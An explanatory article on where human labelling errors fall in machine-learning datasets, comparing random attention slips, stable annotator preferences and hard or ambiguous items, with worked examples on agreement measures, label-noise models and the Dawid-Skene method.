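# Annotator bias, attention slips and hard cases: where human labelling errors fall

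## Labels, annotators and the ways a label can be wrong

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw material such as images, sentences or recordings, to train or test machine-learning systems. Annotators may be crowdworkers, trained contractors or specialists such as radiologists, and they make mistakes. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects published estimates of the share of wrong labels in some well-known datasets: about 6% in both ImageNet (photographs) and the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (names in text), 24% in TACRED (relations between people, places and organisations), and perhaps 30% in GoEmotions (emotions in short texts).

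A percentage of that kind does not show where the wrong labels are. They could come from moments of inattention and fall anywhere, follow the habits of particular annotators, or occur mostly on items that anybody would find difficult. This matters in practice because the statistical models researchers use to correct for wrong labels each assume something about where mistakes fall.

### How people produce labels

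An annotation project starts with a set of categories and written guidelines on when to use each. Guidelines for a linguistic task can run to many pages, while those for crowdworkers often fit on the screen beside the item. Klie and colleagues recommend a pilot on a small batch that includes many awkward items, then labelling in rounds, checking quality and revising the guidelines between rounds. Among the papers they examined that introduced text datasets with human annotation, only 22% reported a pilot study and 18% reported training the annotators.

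Some projects collect one label per item. Others ask several annotators to label each item and combine their votes, usually by majority. *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, is a recent example with twelve annotators. For the label that marks whether one statement supports or attacks another, the vote was unanimous on 67.0% of items and a majority decided a further 31.8%. An adjudicator broke the remaining ties. In other projects, experts set each label themselves. Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical alternative to majority voting in 1979. It estimates how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true class, and weights the votes accordingly. Klie and colleagues found this method in about 1% of the papers where it could have applied and majority voting in 34%, while 46% gave no method.

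The reference label is either the one this process produces or one that experts supply separately. A label error is any label that differs from the reference, so every error count depends on whose judgement determined the reference.

Many teams also measure how far their annotators agree. The plain percentage misleads, because two people who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

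κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman give an example in which two annotators sort 1,000 items into two categories, use both categories equally often, and agree on 900 items. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If both annotators instead put 90% of the items into the same category, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 900 agreements give a kappa of only 0.44.

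Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar measures for larger groups. Researchers often treat data as reliable if it scores at least 0.8, though Klie and colleagues point out that such thresholds have no theoretical foundation. Under certain assumptions, kappa also estimates the proportion of easy items. It does not measure correctness, because annotators can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) stress in *Data Annotation as Measurement*.

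### Slip, bias, hard case and ambiguity

Suppose a café owner asks two friends, Marta and Joel, to sort online reviews into "complaint" and "not a complaint".

Some labels are wrong because of an attention slip, which psychologists call a lapse. For example, an annotator reads the review "Cold soup, rude waiter, never again", reaches for her tea and clicks "not a complaint". She would correct the label at once if she saw the review again.

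Annotator bias is a stable tendency to favour a category or to draw its boundary in a particular place. For example, an annotator might file every review that mentions prices under "complaint", including "Not cheap, but worth every penny", and would do the same tomorrow.

The review "There was not one dish I did not fail to enjoy" is a hard case, meaning an item on which attentive annotators give unreliable or divided labels. A patient reader can work out that the writer enjoyed nothing, so the review is a complaint. Attentive readers will still get it wrong, and the same reader may answer differently on different days.

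The full text of the last review is "I have never had a meal like it". Careful reading does not determine its label, because the sentence fits delight and disgust equally well. An item is ambiguous if it supports more than one defensible label. Ambiguous items tend to be hard because they divide annotators, but the review with the piled-up negatives is hard without being ambiguous. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman make a similar distinction between linguistic categories, where current theory may not settle the label of a hard case, and medical conditions, where even the hardest diagnosis presumably has a true label.

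One wrong label is not enough to tell whether a slip, a bias or a hard case caused it. Having the same annotator label the item again helps, because they will correct a slip but repeat an error caused by bias. Few projects collect this evidence. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported checking annotators against their own earlier labels.

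Their own study looks for the causes in annotation practice. They reviewed 132 publications and, in late 2025, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. From this they identified five sources of trouble, listed here with examples from the café.

| Source | What goes wrong | In the café's reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator does not follow the instructions | Marta's misplaced click |
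| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | Nobody has decided whether "Try oat milk!" is a complaint |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | The review breaks off after "The waiter" |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or assumptions | "They play the radio all day" annoys one reader and pleases another |
| Identity | The annotator is not the kind of person the task calls for | The owner wanted customers' opinions and a chatbot supplied the labels |

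The remedies differ by row. Retraining annotators may reduce errors, but it cannot fix a review whose text is cut off. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that managers nonetheless tend to treat all low agreement between annotators as annotator error, and sometimes refuse to pay for the work.

The list's categories do not exactly match slip, bias, hard case and ambiguity. "Ambiguity" here refers to unclear instructions, and "I have never had a meal like it" would count as impossible. "Error" covers fatigue, which produces slips, but interviewees also used it for the habit of judging a text's sentiment by keywords, which is close to what Joel does with prices. No row covers the annotator who follows the instructions, has all the information and still misreads a difficult sentence. With ten interviewees, all in research roles in North America, the study provides terms for the causes but does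 not estimate how common each one is.

### What "hard" can mean

Researchers use "hard" in at least four senses, and an item can be hard in one of them and easy in another.

Researchers often call an item "hard" when its annotators disagree. Disagreement is easy to measure from the votes, but attention slips also cause it. CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with about 51 human votes each. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found unanimous votes on only 36% of them. If each annotator slipped independently on just 1% of photographs, about 40% of clear pictures would still get at least one wrong vote. With two annotators the measure becomes circular, because any error by just one of them causes the item to count as hard.

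"Hard" can also mean that competent people get the item wrong. If a tumour is faint enough, every radiologist on a panel may miss it, and they will all agree on the wrong label. Detecting this kind of hardness requires a reference label from outside the panel, such as a later biopsy.

Engineers often call an item hard when a trained model is uncertain about it. This uncertainty is easy to compute but is a weak guide to what people find difficult. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight image classifiers and compared them with the human votes in CIFAR-10H. On 50.4% of the photographs, all eight models gave the same label while the human votes divided, and that label was wrong in only 8 of these 5,044 cases. Stray votes probably explain part of the gap. The rank correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement was also low, between 0.24 and 0.35. It reached only 0.41 to 0.55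 on FER+, a set of facial expressions whose categories people dispute far more. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) found a similar result for language data in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, which compared eleven indicators of difficulty using 29 models. The human and model-based indicators correlated positively but not strongly, and one did not rise steadily with the other.

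Theorists tend to think of hardness as closeness to a category boundary. If η(x) is the probability that item x belongs to the positive class, the boundary lies where η(x) is one half. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study a model in which the chance of a wrong label peaks near the boundary and falls on either side. They consider this model reasonable for human annotation, but it is an assumption, not a finding about annotators.

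### Three models of label noise

"Label noise" is the usual name for wrong labels in training data. A noise model specifies P(observed label | true label, item), the probability that an item with a given true label receives a given observed label. The three standard models differ in what that probability may depend on.

Under symmetric noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on neither the item nor its class. With K categories, the observed label is correct with probability 1 − δ, and each wrong label has probability δ/(K − 1). Angluin and Laird introduced the two-category version in the 1980s as random classification noise, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out its theory. In the café example, the cold soup and the piled-up negatives would be equally likely to be mislabelled.

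Class-conditional noise lets the risk depend on the true class and on nothing else:

P(observed label | true label, item) = P(observed label | true label)

A transition matrix then holds the whole model. For the café it might look like this:

| True class | Observed: complaint | Observed: not a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Not a complaint | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Each row adds up to 1. The two error rates, 0.15 and 0.05, would be equal under symmetric noise. Theorists usually require them to sum to less than 1, as in Menon and colleagues' work and *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026). If they summed to exactly 1, the label would give no information about a review's true class. For example, if 70% of complaints and 30% of other reviews were mislabelled, 30% of the reviews in each class would carry the label "complaint".

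With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the item as well as its true class. The cold-soup review might have a 1% chance of a wrong label and the review with piled-up negatives a 50% chance, though both are complaints. The average over all complaints could still be 15%, so the matrix above would be correct on average. An estimated transition matrix is therefore no evidence that all items in a class share one error rate.

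Label noise is instance-dependent if the risk of a wrong label varies with the item, whether or not the item is hard. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) states that difficult or ambiguous instances "are naturally more likely to receive incorrect labels". Joel's errors are also instance-dependent, because they fall on reviews that mention prices, but many of those reviews are perfectly clear. All three models also assume that every item has a true label, and "I have never had a meal like it" may not have one.

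### A higher rate or a larger share

The claim that errors concentrate on hard cases can mean that hard items have a higher error rate, or that most errors are on hard items. Two hypothetical datasets of 1,000 items each show the difference.

| | Hard items | Errors on them | Clear items | Errors on them | Share of errors on hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 200, half of them wrong | 100 | 800, 1% of them wrong | 8 | 93% |
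| Dataset B | 50, half of them wrong | 25 | 950, 10% of them wrong | 95 | 21% |

Hard items have a higher error rate than clear ones in both datasets, but they account for most of the errors only in A. Hard items account for most of the errors when the ratio of their error rate to that of clear items is greater than the ratio of clear items to hard ones. In A, the error rate is 50 times as high on hard items, and there are 4 times as many clear items as hard ones. In B, the error rate is 5 times as high, and there are 19 times as many clear items.

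Hard items can also account for most of the errors without having a higher error rate, because most items may be hard. If 700 of 1,000 items are hard and annotators mislabel 10% of both hard and easy items, 70 of the 100 errors fall on hard items.

Rechecking only the hard items will catch 100 of the 108 errors in A and 25 of the 120 in B. A project team can't tell which case it is in by comparing error rates on hard and clear items unless it also knows how common hard items are.

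### Four views

The simplest view is that mistakes are random slips of attention, equally likely on any item. Other researchers trace them to stable preferences, so knowing who labelled an item helps predict the mistake. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman place unreliable labels in hard cases, where their model has annotators in effect toss a coin, and treat easy items as free of error. A fourth view is that error counts are too high because much of the disagreement on hard cases is human label variation, in which each annotator has a valid reason. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that researchers should separate this variation from annotation error before treating it as noise.

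## The view that mistakes are random slips of attention

An annotator who has labelled four hundred reviews may click the wrong button on the next one, whether it is easy or hard to label. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) observe that computational linguists have often tacitly assumed that wrong labels are random slips of this kind, an assumption they dispute. They cite a 2002 test of sentence-parsing programs that flipped labels at random, "crudely approximating annotation errors". The assumption is convenient because learning algorithms cope well with such errors, and experiments on human perception give it some support.

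### Why learners tolerate random errors

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training, officers search every traveller and tell the official who was smuggling, but they sometimes overlook a stash or accuse an innocent person. Each report has the same probability δ, below one half, of being wrong, regardless of who the traveller is or what happened before.

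If the reports were always right, the official could adopt any rule that fitted every case so far. A single wrong report can eliminate the correct rule, so Angluin and Laird look instead for the rule that disagrees with the fewest reports. Take a rule that misjudges a share d of travellers. It disagrees with a report when the rule is wrong and the report right, or when the rule is right and the report wrong. The rate of disagreement is therefore

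d(1 − δ) + (1 − d)δ = δ + d(1 − 2δ)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a share δ of the reports. Every other rule disagrees more often, because 1 − 2δ is positive whenever δ is below one half. If 20% of reports are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of them, and a rule that misjudges one traveller in ten disagrees with 26%. If 40% are wrong, the two rules disagree with 40% and 42%. The correct rule still disagrees least, but the gap is a third as large, and guaranteeing a good choice takes about nine times as many cases.

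A similar calculation works for each item separately, even when the item does not fully determine its class. If η(x) is again the probability that item x belongs to the positive class, the probability that its observed label is positive is

(1 − δ)η(x) + δ(1 − η(x)) = ½ + (1 − 2δ)(η(x) − ½)

The best classifier labels an item positive when its probability of being positive exceeds one half. Random flips shrink every probability's distance from one half by the same factor, so none crosses it. With a flip rate of δ = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.44. The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best classifier for the correct ones.

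However, Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is computationally intractable in general. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, avoided this problem for a large family of algorithms that use examples only to estimate proportions over a whole sample. One such proportion is the share of complaints among reviews that contain the word "never". Random errors distort it predictably. If annotators flip 10% of labels and 74% of the "never" reviews are labelled "complaint", the true share is (0.74 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20), or 80%. Kearns proved that any efficient algorithm of this type has a version that tolerates any flip rate below one half. Such algorithms existed for almost every class of rules that researchers then knew how to learn efficiently.

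All of this depends on slips being unrelated to an item's content. Suppose annotators mislabel 60% of the reviews with multiple negations. A rule that gets all of those reviews wrong will then disagree with the labels less often than the correct rule, and collecting more reviews will not help.

### Errors on the easiest items

The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason distinguished slips from mistakes. Marta made a slip when she clicked the wrong button even though she understood the cold-soup review. In a mistake, someone does what they intended but the intention was wrong, as when Joel files reviews by price.

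Perception experiments provide a way to estimate how often this happens. In a typical one, an observer sees two displays, only one of which contains a pattern, and has to say which. The experimenter varies the pattern's strength, x. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the probability of a correct answer as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

F(x) rises from 0 for an invisible pattern to 1 for an obvious one. The guess rate γ is the success rate of someone who sees nothing, which is one half when there are two options. The lapse rate λ is the chance of a wrong answer even when the pattern is obvious. The table compares an observer who never lapses with one whose lapse rate is 2%.

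| Pattern | F(x) | Errors with no lapses | Errors with a 2% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Faint | 0.5 | 25% | 26% |
| Clear | 0.9 | 5% | 6.8% |
| Obvious | 1 | 0% | 2% |

Lapses add no errors when the observer is guessing anyway. They add the most when the pattern is obvious, where they cause every error. In a set of 900 obvious items and 100 clear ones, this observer would make 18 errors on the obvious items and about 7 on the clear ones. Nearly three quarters of the errors would fall on the obvious items, even though the error rate on them is lower. The random-slip view is therefore strongest for datasets of mostly easy items.

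Ignoring lapses can badly distort a researcher's other conclusions. Wichmann and Hill give the example of an observer who has answered 49 trials correctly at the highest pattern strength, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. Accuracy at that strength drops from 100% to 98%. If the researcher assumes a lapse rate of zero, the estimated slope of the curve, which measures how quickly performance improves with strength, falls from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve that must reach 100% makes an error on an obvious pattern almost impossible, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to fit that one error. If the researcher lets the lapse rate vary, its estimated value is 1.4% and the slope barely changes.

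Wichmann and Hill restrict the lapse rate to between 0 and 6%, and recommend "extra encouragement, or possibly replacement" for an observer who exceeds that. The range reflects what they expect from well-run laboratory sessions and was not measured on professional annotators. The term "lapse" also partly covers errors that have no other explanation. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999) write in *Fitting the psychometric function* that researchers generally assume perception is perfect at high stimulus strengths and attribute the remaining misses to inattention or faulty equipment.

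Annotators sometimes reject their own earlier labels, as they did in a metaphor study that Beigman and Beigman Klebanov mention. But annotators can also change an answer because the item is hard to decide.

### Long sessions and rare targets

Attention tends to fade during monotonous work. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer moving round a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. A tired annotator might likewise slip more often late in a session, on whatever items come up then.

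The comparison is loose, because Mackworth's signals vanished at once and an annotator can usually look at an item for as long as necessary. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance experiments and medical image screening, where the picture stays up until the reader moves on. Experiments on rare targets are more like annotation. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images often miss things that seldom appear. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose fourfold when the experimenters cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

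These results support part of the random-slip view. People easily miss a kind of target when it is rare, even if they usually find it when it is common, so errors can become more frequent without the items becoming harder to see. But the errors fall mainly on the rare class. If annotators overlook 30% of the tumours in a set of scans and almost never report a tumour that isn't there, the two rows of the transition matrix have very different error rates. Symmetric noise is then the wrong model, although class-conditional noise may still fit.

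Inattention may not be the main cause. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions where targets were rare and conditions where they appeared on roughly half the trials. They measured sensitivity (how well people can tell targets from other things) separately from the criterion (how much evidence people demand before they report a target). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made the criterion stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the figure.

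Wolfe's group also tried to reduce the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists their attempts, which included pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms. The failure of slower answers to help suggests that haste is not the whole problem, but the evidence is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which an enforced delay did reduce the shift in criterion. Attention does change to some extent, since eye-tracking work reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* shows that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare.

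The size of the effect in annotation is also uncertain because Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and annotators seldom get such feedback. In some classification experiments without feedback, people shifted the other way and broadened the rare category to cover more items. A project that labels rare complaints could therefore label too few or too many items as complaints.

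### Lapses that come in runs

The standard lapse model assumes that an observer has the same chance of paying attention on every trial, regardless of what happened on earlier trials. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested this on 37 mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned water by turning a wheel towards that side. They compared the lapse model with one in which a mouse moves between several lasting states, each with its own way of choosing.

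A model with three states predicted the choices better for all 37 animals. In the engaged state the mouse followed the pattern closely, and in the other two it favoured the left or the right. One mouse that was correct on 80% of trials overall was correct on 90% when engaged and on only 60% and 58% in the two biased states. Its chance of staying in the same state from one trial to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98, so a state lasted between about 17 and 50 trials on average. Ashwood and colleagues also found evidence that people switched between strategies in a human experiment. They point out that lapses that occur independently and lapses that come in long runs can produce identical psychometric curves, so a curve of average accuracy cannot be used to tell which occurred.

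Runs of errors need not damage a learning algorithm. Kearns analysed a version of random noise in which the error rate can change from one example to the next, as long as the pattern of changes does not depend on the examples and the average rate stays below one half. Every label in a long stretch can therefore be wrong. Kearns proved that the same classes of rules remain efficiently learnable, using a proof in which the examples are shuffled before the algorithm sees them. The result requires that, at any given moment, every item has the same chance of being mislabelled.

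In an annotation project, this condition depends on the order of the work. If the café owner hands over the reviews in date order, Marta may reach all those from one bad evening just as her concentration lapses. Shuffling the reviews would spread her slips over the whole collection. Shuffling would not help with the kind of bias that Ashwood and colleagues saw in their mice, because an annotator who clicks "not a complaint" thirty times in a row mislabels only the complaints among them.

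Some apparent lapses may not be failures of attention. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, found that rats' lapses depended on the stimulus in ways that inattention and clumsy movements could not explain. When they changed the reward for one of the two responses, only the lapses involving that response changed. They conclude that the rats were trying an uncertain option to see whether it would be rewarded. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (2019) reports something similar in monkeys, whose lapse rates were highest in the sessions where they learned most. If fatigue caused the lapses, we would expect the opposite. Annotators rarely gain or lose anything on a single label, so they have less reason to experiment. Still, the animal results show that an error on an easy item is not by itself evidence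 of inattention.

Careless annotators can make mistakes throughout a job. For *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) recruited 459 people, many of them students working for extra course credit, to rate how well AI-generated videos obeyed physical laws. They looked for raters who gave nearly constant scores, strayed far from their peers, submitted too quickly or never played the video. They removed 107 people (23.3%), most often for constant or near-constant scores. That percentage depends on their thresholds and may not apply to paid crowdworkers.

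A small number of such people can cause most of the errors. Suppose 5 of 100 annotators click at random between two categories, the other 95 slip on 1% of items, and everyone labels the same number of items. The overall error rate is 3.45%, and the five careless annotators cause 72% of the errors. If the project assigns items at random, as Lin and colleagues did, those errors still fall evenly on hard and easy items, but knowing who gave a label would help a great deal in judging whether to trust it.

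### Whether attention varies with difficulty

The random-slip view also assumes that people pay equal attention to hard and easy items. They could instead give up on the hard ones and make more slips there, or concentrate more on them and make more slips on the easy ones.

Lin and colleagues checked whether their raters gave up on hard videos. They sorted the videos into four groups by how much the raters' scores differed, with about 30% in the hardest group. Raters spent the longest time on those videos and were no more likely to skip them, which counts against the idea that people rush through difficult material. However, they were slightly more likely to give a hard video the same score on every question, which is a small sign of rushing. Time on a page is also an imperfect measure of attention, because a person may be rewatching the clip or answering a message. Careless scores may have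 pushed some clear videos into the hardest group.

In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) manipulated attention directly. They asked 120 participants to correct boxes that a computer-vision model had drawn around objects in street scenes, across 1,800 image reviews in total. Some participants, chosen at random, saw each edge of a box coloured from blue to red according to how uncertain the model was about that edge's position. The researchers scored the corrected boxes by how much they overlapped with boxes the researchers had carefully redrawn themselves.

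Average overlap was 88.98% with the colours and 88.28% without, and participants who saw them worked about 7% faster. The benefit depended on the difficulty of the image, which the researchers defined by the model's uncertainty:

| Images | Effect on quality | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Medium | Significant gain (0.53 standard deviations) | About 2.0 seconds faster, not significant |
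| Difficult | Smaller gain (0.29 standard deviations), just short of significance | About 2.8 seconds faster, significant |

Participants without the colours were less likely to adjust a box when the model was more uncertain about it. They spent effort on boxes that were already well placed and left many that needed correcting unchanged. The colours reversed this pattern.

If attention slips were equally common everywhere, directing people's attention should have helped on easy images too. But the model had already placed most boxes well on those images, so there may have been little left to correct. The colours also showed participants where the model was likely to be wrong, so part of the gain may have come from this information rather than from attention. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the model's original boxes, the overall gain was no longer significant, but the gain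 on medium and difficult images combined still was.

Both studies can be right about attention, because Lin and colleagues measured how long people spent on a whole video, whereas Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues measured which parts of an image people chose to correct. An annotator can spend a long time on a crowded street scene and still overlook one misplaced box. The annotator would probably fix the box at once if somebody pointed to it, so the error is an attention slip, but the crowded scene made it more likely.

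## The view that mistakes follow each annotator's preferences

Joel labels reviews that mention prices as "complaint". If most annotators have habits like this, knowing who labelled an item helps predict both how likely an error is and which wrong label to expect. This distinguishes a preference from carelessness, because someone who clicks at random makes many errors but doesn't consistently favour one label.

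### Three annotators and the word "yeah"

A remark that begins with "yeah" may express agreement, or may only show that the speaker is listening. Reidsma and op den Akker (2008), in *Exploiting ‘Subjective’ Annotations*, used such remarks to look for systematic differences between annotators. The remarks came from recorded meetings in which groups of four people designed a television remote control. Three annotators sorted them into four categories: backchannel (a sign of listening), assessment (such as agreement), inform and other. On a meeting that all three labelled, agreement between pairs of annotators was low, with Krippendorff's alpha values of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.45.

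Random errors alone could produce such low agreement. Reidsma and op den Akker therefore trained a separate classifier on each annotator's labels and tested every classifier on separate data from each of the three. A classifier that has learned an annotator's personal habits should do best on that annotator's labels.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on DH | Tested on S9 | Tested on VK |
|---|---|---|---|
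| DH | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| S9 | 59% | 68% | 48% |
| VK | 63% | 57% | 66% |

Models trained on one annotator's labels were 66 to 69% accurate on that annotator's labels and 48 to 64% accurate on another's. Reidsma and op den Akker conclude that some of the disagreement comes from systematic differences in how the annotators understood the categories.

The drop may have other causes, because the three test sets contained different remarks, largely from different meetings. Each group met four times, so a classifier may have done better on its own annotator's data partly because it had been trained on the same speakers. VK also put 22% of training remarks and 26% of test remarks under "other", while the figures for DH and S9 were between 7% and 11%. A classifier trained on few examples of "other" will rarely predict it, and the classifiers trained on DH's and S9's data both did worst on VK's.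 VK may have favoured that category, which would be annotator bias, or may have worked on meetings where unusual remarks were more common. Training and testing on meetings that all three had labelled would distinguish between these explanations.

Reidsma and op den Akker also built a classifier that gave a label only when the three individual classifiers agreed. When it labelled a remark as an assessment, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 66% for a classifier trained on everyone's labels together. But it gave no label so often that it found fewer than 5% of the remarks labelled "other". Reidsma and op den Akker suggest that this classifier captures what the annotators' interpretations have in common, and they do not assume the remaining differences are errors.

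### One confusion matrix per annotator

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene described an alternative to majority voting that estimates such habits and corrects for them. They developed it for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method gives each annotator a separate transition matrix, usually called a confusion matrix.

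With the true labels, anyone could fill in these matrices by counting. With the matrices, anyone could work out the probable true labels. The method starts with neither and alternates between them:

1. Make a first guess at each item's true label, for example from the share of votes for each category.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how common each category is and to fill in each annotator's matrix. If Joel called 40 of 100 apparent non-complaints "complaint", his error rate on that class is 0.40.
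3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example of step 3 that is easy to apply to the café. Suppose 20% of reviews are complaints, and Joel, Marta and a third friend, Ana, have all labelled the same review.

| Annotator | Chance of saying "complaint" when it is one | Chance of saying "complaint" when it is not | Vote on this review |
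|---|---|---|---|
| Joel | 0.75 | 0.40 | Complaint |
| Marta | 0.65 | 0.30 | Complaint |
| Ana | 0.90 | 0.20 | Not a complaint |

For each possible true label, multiply how common it is by the probability of each vote:

Complaint: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Not a complaint: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the review is a complaint is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, even though two of the three annotators labelled it as one. This is partly because complaints are rare. But even if half of all reviews were complaints, the probability would be only 34%, because Joel and Marta often label other reviews as complaints and Ana seldom misses a real one.

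A biased annotator can therefore still be useful. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that someone who always gives the wrong answer to a question with two possible answers is as informative as someone who is always right. Someone who says "complaint" 90% of the time regardless of the review provides no information, and the method gives those votes no weight.

They applied the method to the meanings of 45 English words. Up to 25 crowdworkers labelled each of about 1,000 sentences per word. Some workers overused the first dictionary sense of "help". For 42 of the words, the method assigned 80% of sentences a label with an estimated probability above 0.99, although agreement between trained annotators had an alpha below 0.5 for 20 of the 45 words.

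Those probabilities depend on the assumption that each annotator has the same error rates on all items of a class. In effect, the method fits a class-conditional noise model to each person. Joel's habit breaks the assumption. Suppose 40% of complaints and 40% of other reviews mention prices, and Joel calls all of these reviews complaints but never makes that mistake with a review that doesn't mention prices. His error rate on non-complaints is then 0.40, as in the table. If Joel's vote of "complaint" were the only vote, the method would put the chance that the review is a complaint at 32%, whether or not it mentions prices. In fact, the chance would be 100% for a review without prices and 20% for a review with them, the same as before he voted.

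The method also assumes that annotators make errors independently of one another, given an item's true class. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project in which several annotators missed the same hard-to-spot names. They acknowledge that including item difficulty would have been more realistic. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues compare some models that include it with Dawid and Skene's in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*.

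### Preferences that inflate a classifier's score

Random errors in test labels make a good classifier look worse than it is, because some of its correct answers count as wrong. An annotator's preference for one category can make a classifier look better than it is. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) showed this with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 artificial items in five categories, corrupted the labels, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then measured its accuracy on the other 1,000 against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and against the true ones.

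The network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones when the errors were random, but lower when the simulated annotator overused the rarest category and agreement was low. In the second case, the network had learned to overuse the same category, so its errors matched the annotator's.

As an exaggerated example, suppose half of all reviews are complaints, and an annotator correctly labels all of them but also labels 60% of the other reviews as complaints. A classifier that labels every review a complaint will match 80% of the annotator's labels, but only 50% of its labels will be correct.

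The level of agreement at which scores became inflated depended on how well the items' features predicted their true labels. With a very strong relationship, inflation began when kappa fell below about 0.55. With moderate and strong relationships, it occurred at values between 0.67 and 0.8, which researchers commonly tolerate, and with a weak one it could occur even above 0.8. These thresholds come from a simulation with a single feature and one type of error at a time, so projects cannot apply them directly, but the results show that a kappa of 0.8 does not rule out an inflated score.

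Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements and mention an earlier proposal to compare how often each annotator uses each category. This would reveal Joel's habit, but only if Marta did not share it.

*The explanation makes sense* (2026) gives an example of a shared preference. Two trained researchers independently classified the political leaning of 60 news articles, and their labels were compared with reference labels based on each article's publisher. One researcher matched the reference on 54 articles and the other on 49, and both used "Center" more often than the reference did. Their disagreements came mainly from different thresholds for calling an article biased, not from disputes about which way it leaned. A partisan publisher can print a neutral article, so some of the labels that differ from the reference may be correct.

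### The influence of the previous item

An annotator's standards can also shift during the work. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether the label an annotator had just given affected the next one. They fitted a model of the form

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label

with a logistic version for yes-or-no tasks. If annotators judged each item separately, β₁ would be zero.

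In two yes-or-no tasks, annotators tended to switch answers from one item to the next. One task asked whether a sentence followed from another, and the other asked which of two events came first. After Mathur and colleagues excluded people who gave the same answer throughout, the coefficient for the previous answer (β₁) was −0.192 in the first task and −0.511 in the second. These coefficients imply that an item with a 50% chance of a "yes" after a "no" would have about a 45% chance after a "yes" in the first task and 37% in the second. One possible explanation is the gambler's fallacy, where people expect even a short run of answers to be balanced. Another is contrast with the previous item.

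Scores for machine translations showed the opposite pattern. A translation scored lower after a bad one and higher after a good one, with a gap of 0.18 standard deviations. The effect was small among reliable workers and shrank as they worked through a batch of 100, which suggests they were still settling on a scale at the start. It was much stronger among workers whose scores had failed quality checks. Mathur and colleagues found no significant effect for individual emotions in news headlines.

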